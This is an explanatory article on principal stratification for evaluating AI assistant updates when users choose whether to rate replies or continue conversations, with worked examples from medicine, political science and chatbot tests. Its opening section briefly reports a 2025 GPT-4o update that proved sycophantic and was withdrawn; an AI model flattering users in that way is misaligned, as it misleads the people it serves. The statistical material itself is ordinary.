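# Principal stratification for evaluating AI systems when users choose whether to respond

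## Why comparing the users who respond can mislead

Principal stratification is a statistical method for measuring the effect of an intervention that also changes which people have an outcome to measure. The statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin described it in 2002. A standard use is in medical trials, where a drug may change both how patients feel after a year and which patients live that long. The method groups people by how they would respond under each alternative, then compares outcomes within a group that stays the same. Companies that run AI assistants face the same problem when they judge a new model by user ratings, because rating is voluntary and a new model can change which users give ratings.

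Real launches depend on such ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a ChatGPT update goes through, ending with a small A/B test that compares users given the new version with users of the old one. In this test, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025 these measures favoured an update to the model GPT-4o that proved noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days of launch. OpenAI says its tests lacked the right signals for sycophancy. It does not consider whether the update also changed who gave feedback, so it remains unclear whether selection distorted the results.

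### A test with two sets of raters

Suppose a provider wants to know how much users like a less flattering assistant. It randomly assigns 10,000 users to the old version and another 10,000 to the new one. Each user may rate one reply thumbs up or thumbs down.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users who rated a reply | 600 | 900 |
| Positive ratings | 450 | 660 |
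| Positive share of ratings | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| Positive ratings per 100 assigned users | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The positive share of ratings falls by 1.7 percentage points, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because different kinds of users chose to rate in each arm. A product team might therefore be wrong to read the drop as a small loss of satisfaction caused by less flattery. The drop could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.3 points. A larger test would solve only the second problem. With a million users in each arm and the same percentages, the standard error would shrink to 0.23 points, which would make chance an unlikely explanation, but the raters in the two arms would still differ.

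To see how much this matters, suppose that everyone who would rate the old version would also rate the new one. Random assignment then puts about 600 such people in the new arm, and the other 300 or so raters there are people whom only the new version moved to click. The provider can count 660 positive ratings in that arm. It cannot tell how they divide between the 600 and the 300, and each of these divisions fits the data:

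| Positive among the 600 | Positive among the 300 | Change for the 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 480 (80%) | 180 (60%) | up 5 points |
| 450 (75%) | 210 (70%) | none |
| 420 (70%) | 240 (80%) | down 5 points |

In the top row, the steady raters like the new version more, but it scores lower among all users who respond because it also draws ratings from people who are harder to please.

### What random assignment guarantees

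*Assignment*, Z, is 1 if a user gets the new version and 0 if they get the old one. *Engagement*, S, is 1 if the user does what makes the outcome observable, here rating a reply, and 0 otherwise. The *outcome*, Y, is whether the reply satisfied the user, which is what the provider wants to compare. *Covariates*, X, are facts about the user or the prompt that were fixed before the version could have any effect, such as the user's country or the text of the first message.

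Each user also has *potential outcomes*, the values that he or she would show under each version: S(0) and Y(0) under the old, S(1) and Y(1) under the new. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Rubin later extended it to causal questions in general. The effect of the new version on one user's satisfaction is Y(1) − Y(0), and nobody can observe it, because the user gets only one version. (The notation also assumes that one user's values do not depend on which version other users get, an assumption that could fail if colleagues pass the assistant's answers around.)

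Averages are within reach, thanks to random assignment. A coin toss knows nothing about the user, so Z is independent of the covariates and of all four potential values. The two arms contain, up to chance, the same mix of patient and impatient people and of habitual complainers. If the provider could observe Y for all 20,000 users, a plain subtraction would give the average effect:

$$E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)].$$

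The guarantee covers anything the provider records for every assigned user. The rise in the rating rate from 6% to 9%, a gap of about eight standard errors, is therefore an effect of the new version. The new version also raised thumbs up from 4.5 to 6.6 per 100 users and thumbs down from 1.5 to 2.4. Statisticians call a comparison that keeps all users in their randomly assigned arms an intent-to-treat analysis. The analysis is sound, but here it measures the effect on clicking, and an increase in both kinds of clicks is little evidence of whether people liked the replies.

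Once the analysis keeps only raters, the subtraction gives something else:

$$E[Y\mid Z=1,S=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0,S=1]=E[Y(1)\mid S(1)=1]-E[Y(0)\mid S(0)=1].$$

The first average on the right is over people who would rate the new version, and the second is over people who would rate the old one. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, call this quantity the net treatment difference. Their example is a company that offers its staff flexible hours and then counts sick days among current employees. The programme may reduce sick days, but it may also retain people with chronic illnesses who would otherwise have left. Average sick days could then rise even though no individual takes more of them. The company may still care about the net figure because it has to cover the absences. But the figure is not, in general, a causal effect, because the two averages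 can cover different people. Similarly, the provider might use the 1.7-point drop to forecast its average rating after a full launch, but cannot tell from it whether the new version served anyone worse.

### The warning against post-treatment selection

A rating comes after the intervention and may depend on it, which makes keeping only the raters a case of *post-treatment selection*. The political scientists Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give the general argument. Suppose satisfaction depends on the version, with effect τ, and on an unmeasured trait u, with strength γ. Let u be how easily a person is pleased. Adapted to raters, their result is

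$$\text{difference among raters}=\tau+\gamma\,\bigl(E[u\mid Z=1,S=1]-E[u\mid Z=0,S=1]\bigr).$$

Random assignment makes the bracketed term zero on average across all users, but among those who respond (S = 1), it is zero only by coincidence or by assumption. If the new version encourages users to rate replies, those who rated the old version must have needed more inclination of their own, and that inclination may be related to how easy they are to please. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) traces many biases in epidemiology to conditioning on a common effect of two variables, where one is the exposure or a cause of it and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. Rating a reply is such a common effect whenever both the version and the user's temperament influence whether the user rates it.

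The bias can have either sign and any size. An experiment that Montgomery and colleagues ran in 2017 shows how large it can get. They recruited 1,234 people online and showed them a short biography of a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a random half, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Across all who answered, this addition lowered support for keeping the judge by 0.214 on a four-point scale. To illustrate a practice they warn against, the researchers then split the sample by how close participants felt to the judge's ideology, which they had measured after showing the biography. The estimated effect was 0.257 among those who felt close and −0.460 among the rest.

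Both estimates were statistically significant, but the positive one came from a change in who felt close to the judge. Reading about Trump made people rate her about one point more conservative on a seven-point scale. The people who felt close to her in that arm were therefore more conservative themselves (4.63 on the same scale) than those who felt close to her in the other arm (3.65). Participants had stated their own ideology before reading the biography, so the treatment could not have changed it, and the difference between the arms came only from selection.

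Specialists have known of the problem for decades, but it is easy to overlook. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, and found that 35 conditioned on a variable the treatment might have affected. Nine of the 35 showed that it had. They also counted attrition, where participants stop answering rather than being dropped by the researchers. A ratings dashboard is closest to this case.

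### Three ways for ratings to be missing

This is also a missing-data problem. The 18,500 users who gave no rating have some level of satisfaction, but the provider has no record of it. Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing.

Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the chance of having one does not depend on Y, X or Z: P(S = 1 | Y, X, Z) = P(S = 1). For example, a storage fault might delete every tenth rating, regardless of its value or who gave it. This strict condition fails in the running example, because 6% of users rated one version and 9% rated the other. A looser condition could still hold, in which raters are a random subset of the users in each arm. Comparing raters would then be fair, even if the response rates differed.

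Ratings are *missing at random* if, given the recorded facts, the chance of having a rating does not depend on satisfaction: P(S = 1 | Y, X, Z) = P(S = 1 | X, Z). Suppose paying subscribers rate more often than free users and are more critical, but within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same version are equally likely to rate. Raters are then unrepresentative of users overall, but still representative of users in the same group with the same version. Causal inference researchers often call this condition *response ignorability*.

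The term "missing at random" misleads people, as Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain with simulated medical records in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* In their simulation, blood pressure is missing for 80% of young people without cardiovascular disease and 10% of elderly people with it. The people with a reading are older and sicker, so their average pressure is higher than that of the people without one. The data still count as missing at random because, among people of the same age group and disease status, those with and without a reading have similar blood pressure.

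Ratings are *missing not at random* if satisfaction still affects the chance of a rating among users with the same version and the same recorded facts. For example, users whose code fails may be more likely to leave a rating than users whose code runs. Comparing ratings can then make the better version look worse. Suppose each version has 10,000 users. If 90% like the old version, and 5% of satisfied users and 15% of dissatisfied users rate it, it gets 450 positive and 150 negative ratings, as in the example. Suppose 92% like the new version, but it also makes users more willing to object, so about 7.2% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users rate it. It then gets about 660 positive and 240 negative ratings. The positive share of ratings falls from 75% to about 73%, although satisfaction among all users rises from 90% to 92%.

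Authors define "missing at random" differently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that Rubin's founding 1976 paper applied the term only to the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, and did not use the phrase "missing completely at random". Most later writers require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The formulas above use this stronger definition, which is the one that matters for whether an estimate converges on the right answer as data accumulate.

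Whichever definition analysts adopt, they cannot confirm from the ratings alone that ratings are missing at random. Bhaskaran and Smeeth point out that a test would need the missing values. Analysts have to justify the assumption from knowledge of why people respond. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, give conditions for it based on the causal paths that link a variable to the reasons for its absence. They also show that whether the assumption holds depends on which variables are included, and that adding variables can make it fail. In a Stockholm health survey, their analysis indicated that income should be left out of the model, and including it moved the estimated effects towards zero. A provider that adjusts for everything it has logged about its users may therefore get less accurate estimates than one that adjusts for a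 few well-chosen variables.

### The filters between a user and a dataset

Clicking a rating is only one of the steps that determine whether a user's experience enters the data. For each step, the provider has to consider whether the version of the system a user got could have affected that user's chance of completing it.

| Filter | Can the version affect who passes? | Result of keeping only those who pass |
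|---|---|---|
| Consent to data use, given before the test | No | A fair comparison, for consenting users only |
| Consent changed during the test | Yes | Possible bias |
| Continuing the conversation | Yes | Possible bias |
| Clicking a rating | Yes | Possible bias |
| Random sampling of assigned users by a fixed rule | No | A fair comparison, with more noise |
| Sampling logs by length, content or feedback | Yes | Possible bias |

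Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues at Apple (2022) make the same distinction in *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation*, using the example of a shopping app that tests product videos. Only people with the latest version of the app can enter the test. They may be more enthusiastic customers than most, but the requirement applies equally to both arms, so the comparison stays valid for people like them. Customers in the video arm must also download a configuration file, while those in the control arm don't have to. Downloads fail more often on weak connections, and people with weak connections may also buy less. Dropping the customers whose downloads failed would leave the video arm with better-connected customers, whose extra purchases could be mistaken for an effect of the video.

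A privacy setting chosen last year is a covariate, because the version being tested could not have affected it. But if a user opts out during the test because they dislike the new assistant's manner, the version has affected which data the provider sees. Selection by consent and selection by rating also overlap. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still send feedback on a reply. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years when a user clicks thumbs up or down. A set of stored conversations can therefore include some that were kept only because a user chose to rate a reply.

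Comparisons are also difficult when users choose whether to continue the conversation. A user who never clicks still has an opinion of the reply, but a user who leaves after the second message never receives a fifth reply, so its quality is undefined rather than missing. Comparing fifth replies across versions includes only the users who stayed, and the version they used influenced whether they stayed.

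The provider's own sampling can bias the comparison, even though the provider controls it. Drawing users at random from each arm is harmless, but drawing conversations at random is riskier. If the new version leads some people to start more conversations, those people make up a larger share of the sample, even though every conversation had the same chance of selection. If the provider draws only long or flagged conversations, the assistant's behaviour directly affects which ones are sampled.

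A provider can check some of this by logging each step and comparing the share of users who pass it in each arm, as Wong and colleagues recommend. In the running example, the check fails at the rating step, 6% against 9%, which is much more informative than a pass would be. If both versions had drawn 600 ratings, the new one might still have gained 200 raters who enjoy blunt answers and lost 200 who enjoyed the compliments. Montgomery and colleagues warn against relying on such a balance test because bias is ruled out only if the intervention leaves every person's response unchanged, which equal totals cannot establish.

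## The four groups of users and the effect among those who would always engage

Two versions can have equal engagement totals even if some users would engage only under one and others only under the other, because a total does not record what each person would have done under the other version. Frangakis and Rubin classify each user by two potential values of engagement, S(0) and S(1), which gives four groups. They called these groups *principal strata*, and U denotes a user's group.

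| S(0) | S(1) | Group | With a rating button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Always-engaged | Habitual raters, who click whichever version they get |
| 0 | 1 | Engaged only under the new version | People whom a blunt answer provokes into clicking |
| 1 | 0 | Engaged only under the old version | People who click to return a compliment |
| 0 | 0 | Never-engaged | People who ignore the button |

A user's group is fixed before the test, although she rates during it. A user who would rate only the new version belongs to the same group in either arm. If she gets the old version, she doesn't rate it, so the provider sees S(0) = 0 and never learns S(1). Random assignment determines which of the two values the provider sees but changes neither. Ding and Lu (2016), in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, therefore treat U as a covariate, like age or country, except that nobody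 can observe it directly. Random assignment balances U across the arms, so a comparison within one group is between similar users.

A user's group, U, depends on the two versions under test and on the design of the button. If the provider moves the button or tests a third model, some people will change groups.

### Which groups each arm mixes together

The provider observes assignment and engagement, which sort users into four cells. Each cell contains two groups:

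| | Rated a reply | Did not rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Always-engaged; engaged only under the old version | Engaged only under the new version; never-engaged |
| New version | Always-engaged; engaged only under the new version | Engaged only under the old version; never-engaged |

Writing π for the share of users in each group, the response rates of 6% and 9% in the running example give

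$$\pi_{\text{always}}+\pi_{\text{old only}}=0.06,\qquad \pi_{\text{always}}+\pi_{\text{new only}}=0.09,$$

and the four shares add up to 1. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so many divisions fit. Here are three of them, per 10,000 users:

| Always | New only | Old only | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 0 | 9,100 |
| 400 | 500 | 200 | 8,900 |
| 0 | 900 | 600 | 8,500 |

A larger test would not narrow the choice between rows, because randomisation reveals how many people engage under each version but not how many would engage under both. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) makes the same point about survival in medical trials. Assuming monotonicity would select the top row, where the new version puts nobody off rating. In the bottom row, the always-engaged group is empty.

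### The effect among the always-engaged

The *always-engaged effect* is

$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid S(0)=S(1)=1].$$

Both averages cover the same people, all of whom would supply an outcome under either version. Medical statisticians call the effect among these people the survivor average causal effect, because in their trials S usually records whether a patient is alive.

Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, shows how far this effect can lie from a comparison of observed survivors. He invented a drug trial with deliberately extreme numbers, in which the outcome is a score for quality of life:

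| Group | Share of patients | Average score with drug | Average score without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Live only with the drug | 40% | 600 | – |
| Live only without the drug | 20% | – | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | – | – |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60% and adds 200 points for the patients who live either way, but an analyst who compared survivors would conclude that it lowers scores by 50 points. Survivors who take the drug average 700, with a third from the top row and two thirds from the row below it. Survivors in the control arm average 750, with half from the top row and half from the third row. The drug lowers the treated average by keeping alive many people in poor health, who have low scores.

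### Unrecorded and undefined outcomes

The argument for the always-engaged effect depends on whether the outcome exists but is unobserved, as when a user has an opinion but gives no rating, or doesn't exist, as when the assistant never wrote the reply whose quality would be measured. Analysts often treat these cases as the same.

When users have opinions that go unrecorded, the average effect on satisfaction across all users, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is well defined, even if it is hard to estimate. But if a user's conversation would stop after four replies under one version and not the other, the effect on tenth-reply quality is undefined for that user, so it can't be averaged across all users.

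Ortholand, Lee and Bind (2026), in *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death*, mark the difference in their table of potential outcomes. A question mark stands for a number that exists but was not observed in the trial, and an asterisk stands for an outcome after death, which is not a number. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, applies the same distinction to an experiment in which researchers emailed US election officials a question about voter ID, signing some emails with Latino names and others with non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers also wanted to know whether the replies to Latino names were less friendly, but a reply that was never sent has no friendliness. Coppock sorts the officials into the same four groups and calls those who would answer either name "Always-Responders",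 the only group for which an effect on friendliness exists.

One dataset can contain both kinds of gap. In *Time-smoothed inverse probability weighted estimation of effects of generalized time-varying treatment strategies*, McGrath, Kawahara and colleagues (2025) use medical records to study weight change in people on antidepressants. A patient may have no recorded weight in month six because he did not visit a clinic or because he had died, and the researchers keep separate indicators for the two. A chatbot test likewise needs one variable for whether a conversation reached the tenth reply and another for whether anyone rated it.

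Consider a safety update that gives the assistant a firmer tone and also cuts off any conversation that a classifier flags as abusive. Reviewers grade the tenth reply of every conversation that gets that far, so no grade is missing for want of a click. Each user has one conversation, and S now records whether it reaches the tenth reply. Suppose the truth for every 1,000 users is:

| Group | Users | Good tenth replies, old version | Good tenth replies, new version |
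|---|---|---|---|
| Reach it under both versions | 400 | 280 (70%) | 300 (75%) |
| Reach it only under the old version | 100 | 40 (40%) | No tenth reply |
| Reach it only under the new version | 0 | – | – |
| Never reach it | 500 | No tenth reply | No tenth reply |

Among conversations that reach the tenth reply, the share of good ones rises from 64% (320 of 500) to 75% (300 of 400). Of that 11-point gain, 5 points are the effect among users who would always engage. The other 6 points aren't an improvement for anyone, because they come from removing 100 conversations that were going badly.

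### Users, conversations and messages

The groups also depend on what the provider counts as one unit.

| Unit | Engaged means | Does the unit exist before the version can act? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Rates at least one reply during the test | Yes |
| Conversation | Gets at least one rating | Only the user's first, if the user had already decided to start it |
| Message | Its reply gets a rating | Only the opening message of that conversation |

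A user might have ten conversations under either version and rate only one of them, the third under the old version and the seventh under the new. That user is always-engaged, but none of the conversations are, because no single conversation would be rated under both versions. A team that defines the effect by user but computes it from a table of conversations therefore ends up estimating a different effect. It also gives a user with forty conversations forty times the weight of a user with one.

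Later conversations are also hard to compare. If the new version makes someone keen enough to open a twelfth conversation, they might not have had a twelfth conversation under the old version. Individual messages are even harder to compare. A user writes the third message after reading two replies and would have written a different one after different replies, so the two versions' replies to the third message answer different questions.

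A provider can avoid this by holding the conversation so far fixed and randomly choosing which version writes the next reply. Everything up to that point becomes a covariate, and the always-engaged messages are those whose reply the user would rate whichever version wrote it. This method measures only the effect of changing one reply after a given history, and a user who talks to the new version for a month will have a different history.

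Even when the unit is the user, membership in the always-engaged group depends on the point in the conversation. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, warn against comparing survivor effects at different times, since fewer patients belong to the always-survivor group at one year than at three months. A chart of the always-engaged effect at replies 5, 10 and 20 would likewise cover three different groups of users, and the line could rise simply because less patient users had dropped out of the group.

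Defining engagement more finely may leave too few users to compare. Robins, Rotnitzky and Vansteelandt, in *Discussion of "Principal stratification designs"*, imagine comparing deaths between vigilant and careless drivers among people who would have a car accident whether vigilant or careless. Vigilant drivers avoid minor accidents, so theirs are mostly head-on collisions. They may die more often for that reason alone, because "accident" covers very different events. The natural fix is to require the same kind of accident under both conditions, but then hardly anyone may qualify. The same problem arises with the tenth reply. A user who reaches it under both versions may be asking about a tax form in one case and quarrelling with the assistant in the other. If the provider counts only users whose first nine exchanges would have been identical, the group is probably empty.

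### The dispute over the target

James Robins proposed the always-survivor comparison in 1986, before Frangakis and Rubin and with more reservations than they later had. In *Conditional separable effects*, Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020) recount that history and set out the objections sceptics have raised since.

Rubin argues that no other group has an effect to measure. Any number that an analyst assigns to a dead patient's quality of life is a judgement about how bad death is, and patients differ on that. A frail 90-year-old may prefer a score of 600 to death, while an Olympic athlete may not. Rubin also shows that scoring death as zero can hide a benefit. If the four groups in his example were equal in size, the drug would leave overall survival unchanged and the average effect would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0)/4 = 0. The analyst would then report no benefit from a drug that helps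 everyone whose scores allow a comparison.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal graphs, accepts this use of the method but objects to confining every analysis to effects within strata. In *Principal Stratification* (2011), he grants that the effect on people who would survive regardless of treatment can be the real research question. But he argues that "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions," and complains that researchers adopt this target because the framework supplies it, without explaining why that group matters.

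Stensrud and colleagues object that nobody can observe who the always-survivors are, and that the group may be highly unusual or may not exist. In a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen discussed an HIV vaccine's effect on viral load in people who would catch the virus with or without the vaccine. He pointed out that researchers cannot identify those people in the trial, let alone in the next population, where behaviour may have changed in response to the trial's results. Devan Mehrotra, whose team had made this its primary analysis in an HIV vaccine trial, replied that he was uncomfortable with advice to "turn around and run" from the method.

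Some of this matters less for software. *Chasing Shadows* (2024) considers aiming the analysis at patients with a high predicted chance of belonging to the group, but dismisses this as of limited use because clinicians will rarely have such predictions when they treat someone. A software provider could compute the prediction for every account and use it to choose a version. But most launches go to everybody, so the decision also affects people outside the group. Zhao and colleagues raise this as an ethical concern in medicine, where a recommendation based on always-survivors may expose other patients to a treatment that does not help them or harms them.

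Rubin's argument is strong for the safety update, where 100 of every 1,000 users have a tenth reply under only one version. It does not apply to the rating button, because users who don't rate still have a level of satisfaction, so there is an effect across all users. A provider that reports the always-engaged effect for the button does so because the effect across all users is harder to estimate. That can be a good reason, but the two effects are still different quantities. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* makes this point about trials with deaths, calling the survivor effect "a different target, not an identified version of the same one". In the running example, the always-engaged are at most 6% of users, and a five-point gain for them is compatible with a loss for the rest.

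### What the alternatives would measure

The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on the safety update:

| Measure | Old version | New version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that reach the tenth reply | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| Good tenth replies, among conversations that reach it | 64% | 75% | +11 |
| Good tenth replies, always-engaged users | 70% | 75% | +5 |
| Users who get a good tenth reply, counting a missing reply as bad | 32% | 30% | −2 |

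Ortholand and colleagues recommend reporting the survivor effect with the effect on survival time, so that readers see changes in both the outcome and who survives to have one. The provider would similarly report the 5-point gain for the always-engaged next to either the average number of replies per conversation in each arm or the 10-point fall in the first row.

The last row is a *composite outcome*, which counts a user as a success only if they engage and the result is good. It covers everyone, and random assignment alone is enough to estimate it. Coppock does the same with the election officials by counting an unsent email as "not friendly". By this measure, Latino names received friendly replies 6 points less often, with a standard error of 1.7. Among officials who answered, the drop was 3.5 points with a standard error of 2.0, which is not statistically significant. The composite estimate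 is more precise partly because it measures a different effect, in which some of the 6 points reflect emails that officials never sent, whatever their tone would have been.

Coppock also tried to estimate the effect on the Always-Responders. The original researchers had matched officials in pairs, and in 719 pairs both members answered. If all of these officials would also have answered the other name, the effect on them was about −5.5 points. Without that assumption, the data were consistent with any effect between −66 and +65 points.

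A composite outcome needs a score for conversations where the outcome is missing, and the obvious score may be perverse for a safety intervention. The update cuts off abusive conversations on purpose, so counting each cut-off as a bad reply penalizes the product whenever the classifier works correctly. If reviewers judged all 100 cut-offs correct and the provider counted them as good outcomes, the new version would score 40% against 32% for the old one, a gain of 8 points instead of a loss of 2. Both figures are valid causal effects, and the sign depends on a value judgement that the provider ought to publish alongside the number.

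Zhao and colleagues propose *marginal* measures, which cover the whole population without scoring the missing outcomes. They compare each person's outcomes over the period that he or she would live through under either treatment. For conversations, let T(0) and T(1) be the number of replies a user would receive under each version, and let M be the smaller of the two. With equal weight on every reply, the measure is

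$$E\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{r=1}^{M}\{Y_r(1)-Y_r(0)\}\right],$$

where Y<sub>r</sub> is the quality of reply r. If a conversation would run to twelve replies under the old version and the new one would cut it off after four, the first four replies enter the comparison. Replies five to twelve go into a separate summary of what only the old version provides, which for this update might be where most of the harm occurs. The 500 users who never reach a tenth reply count as well. But M depends on both versions, so nobody can observe it for any user, and estimating the measure takes untestable assumptions much like those behind the always-engaged effect.

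Baklicharov, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2026), in *Robust evaluation of treatment effects in longitudinal studies with truncation by death*, avoid that problem by pairing different people. They draw one person from each arm and compare the two at the last moment when both are still in the study. If one user has four replies and the other has twelve, the provider would compare them at the fourth reply. Random assignment is enough to estimate this quantity. The people still present may differ between the arms, but this selection bias was small in their simulations.

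Zhao and colleagues' reanalysis of a prostate cancer trial with 487 men shows how much the choice matters in practice. The trial scored quality of life from 0 to 100. The estimated advantage of one chemotherapy over the other was 6.0 points among men who would survive a year on either, and 1.5 points for all the men, averaged over the time they would live through on either. Both confidence intervals included zero, so the trial does not show that the true effects differ, but a reader given only one estimate could easily have formed a different impression from a reader given only the other.

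*Conditional separable effects*, the proposal of Stensrud and colleagues, require the researcher to split the treatment into a part that affects the outcome and a part that affects survival. With drugs the split is often hypothetical, because no chemist has made the two halves. Software is easier to take apart. The safety update consists of a tone and a cut-off rule, and the provider could run a test with four arms, one for each combination. Write t = 1 for the new tone and c = 1 for an active cut-off. The effect of the tone, for a given setting of the cut-off, is

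$$E[Y(t{=}1,c)-Y(t{=}0,c)\mid S(c)=1].$$

S(c) = 1 means that a conversation reaches the tenth reply under cut-off setting c, whichever tone the user gets. Suppose the new tone produces the 5-point gain for the 400 always-engaged users and makes no difference to the other 100. With the cut-off active, only the 400 reach the tenth reply, and the effect is 5 points. With it off, all 500 do, and the effect is 4 points. The provider can see who reaches the tenth reply under a given setting, but not who is always-engaged. In this example, the effect with the cut-off active equals the always-engaged effect because the cut-off only shortens conversations and does not change the replies in those it leaves alone.

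All this assumes that the tone does not itself change who reaches the tenth reply, a condition Stensrud and colleagues call partial isolation. A four-arm test can refute it by showing that, at the same cut-off setting, more users stay to the tenth reply with one tone than with the other. The condition may well fail with a chatbot, since a firmer tone could easily make people leave. McGrath and colleagues suggest choosing an outcome measured before the treatment can affect who is still there. For the safety update, that could mean grading first replies, which every user receives unless the classifier flags the opening message.

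## Estimating which users would always engage

Randomisation alone gives the provider three equations for the sizes of four groups. *Monotonicity* removes one group by assuming that anyone who would rate the old version would also rate the new one, so S(1) ≥ S(0) for every user. With no users who would rate only the old version, the provider can work out the other three sizes by counting how many users rate each version.

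### From two response rates to three group sizes

Let p<sub>0</sub> be the share of users who engage under the old version and p<sub>1</sub> the share who engage under the new one, here 6% and 9%. A user who got the old version and rated it has S(0) = 1. Under monotonicity S(1) = 1 as well, so every rater in the old arm is always-engaged. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of groups, so the always-engaged are 6% of all users. Similarly, a user who got the new version and did not rate it has S(1) = 0 and therefore S(0) = 0, which makes the never-engaged 91%. Everyone else engages only under the new version:

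$$\pi_{\text{always}}=p_0=6\%,\qquad \pi_{\text{new only}}=p_1-p_0=3\%,\qquad \pi_{\text{never}}=1-p_1=91\%.$$

Joffe, Small and Hsu gave an early general statement of this result in *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* (2007). The middle figure is the least certain in relative terms, because it is a difference between two estimates. With 10,000 users per arm, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3% to 3.7%.

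We can use the same reasoning to identify the group of some users but not others. The 600 raters in the old arm are all always-engaged, so the share of them who gave a positive rating, 75%, estimates the average of Y(0) among always-engaged users. Each of the 900 raters in the new arm has only a two-in-three chance of being always-engaged.

Some interventions can only reduce engagement, such as a rule that cuts conversations off and changes nothing else. The monotonicity assumption is then reversed, so no user engages only with the new system. The always-engaged make up p<sub>1</sub> of users, the old-only group p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>, and the never-engaged 1 − p<sub>0</sub>.

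### Principal scores

The subtraction also works within any set of users who share the same covariates. The *principal score* is the probability of belonging to a principal stratum given covariates. Writing p<sub>0</sub>(x) and p<sub>1</sub>(x) for the engagement rates among users with covariates x, monotonicity gives

$$e_{\text{always}}(x)=p_0(x),\qquad e_{\text{new only}}(x)=p_1(x)-p_0(x),\qquad e_{\text{never}}(x)=1-p_1(x).$$

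Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 users in each arm pay for a subscription:

| | Subscribers | Free users |
|---|---|---|
| Users per arm | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Rated the old version | 300 (15%) | 300 (3.75%) |
| Rated the new version | 400 (20%) | 500 (6.25%) |
| Score: always-engaged | 15% | 3.75% |
| Score: engaged only under the new version | 5% | 2.5% |
| Score: never-engaged | 80% | 93.75% |
| Chance that a new-version rater is always-engaged | 75% | 60% |

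The chances in the last row are the raw material for weights that make the new version's raters resemble the always-engaged.

Principal scores also help answer the complaint that nobody knows who the always-engaged are, because they let the provider describe the group without identifying its members. Subscribers make up 20% of all users but 50% of the always-engaged. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (Barnatchez, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing such comparisons next to every estimate of a survivor effect. One of its measures is the standardised difference, which is the covariate's average among all users minus its average among the always-engaged, divided by its standard deviation among all users. For subscriptions it is (0.2 − 0.5)/0.4 = −0.75, which is large.

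The description of always-engaged users requires monotonicity but no assumption about outcomes, so it can be right even when the effect estimate is wrong. In a randomised test, it also remains valid if the model of engagement is badly chosen, because the users who rated the old version are already a sample of the always-engaged. Barnatchez and colleagues designed the measure for repeated follow-ups and applied it to a database of more than forty trials in the nerve disease ALS. A provider could use it to show how the users who always reach reply 20 differ from those who always reach reply 5.

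### Fitting the scores with many covariates

Counting works when users fall into only a few categories. A provider that also wants to use country, account age and past activity will need a regression, and *Principal Score Methods* (Feller, Mealli and Miratrix, 2016) describes two ways to fit one.

The simpler method is to run a separate logistic regression in each arm. The old arm's regression predicts p<sub>0</sub>(x) for every user, the new arm's predicts p<sub>1</sub>(x), and subtraction gives the remaining group probabilities. Because the regressions are fitted separately, the predicted p<sub>1</sub>(x) can be smaller than the predicted p<sub>0</sub>(x). For a user with an unusual combination of covariates, they might predict a 7% chance of rating the old version and a 5% chance of rating the new one, which gives the new-only group a probability of −2%.

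A joint fit avoids this. Ding and Lu use a single multinomial logistic regression, which gives each user three positive probabilities that add up to one. Because many users' groups are unknown, they fit it with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between filling in the groups and refitting the model:

1. Choose starting values for the three probabilities.
2. Enter each user whose group is known once, with full weight. Enter every other user twice. A new-version rater counts partly as always-engaged and partly as new-only, in proportion to the current probabilities, and an old-version non-rater counts partly as new-only and partly as never-engaged.
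3. Refit the regression to these weighted entries, then return to step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

In the running example without covariates, if the starting values give each group a third of users, Step 2 splits the 900 new-version raters evenly between the always-engaged and the new-only, 450 to each. It splits the 9,400 old-version non-raters evenly between the new-only and the never-engaged. The refitted shares are 5.25% always-engaged, 25.75% new-only and 69% never-engaged. Further rounds bring these to 6%, 3% and 91%, the same shares that subtraction gave directly.

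The joint fit never produces a negative probability, but it can hide violations of monotonicity because it assumes monotonicity holds. Where the new version reduces engagement, the fit returns a new-only share close to zero and gives no warning. Running the separate regressions first is therefore useful, because they show which users have predictions that conflict with monotonicity. If there are few such users and the shortfall is within sampling error, the joint fit or coarser categories will do. But a clear fall in engagement among a large, recognisable set of users means that monotonicity is false, and a different fitting method won't fix that.

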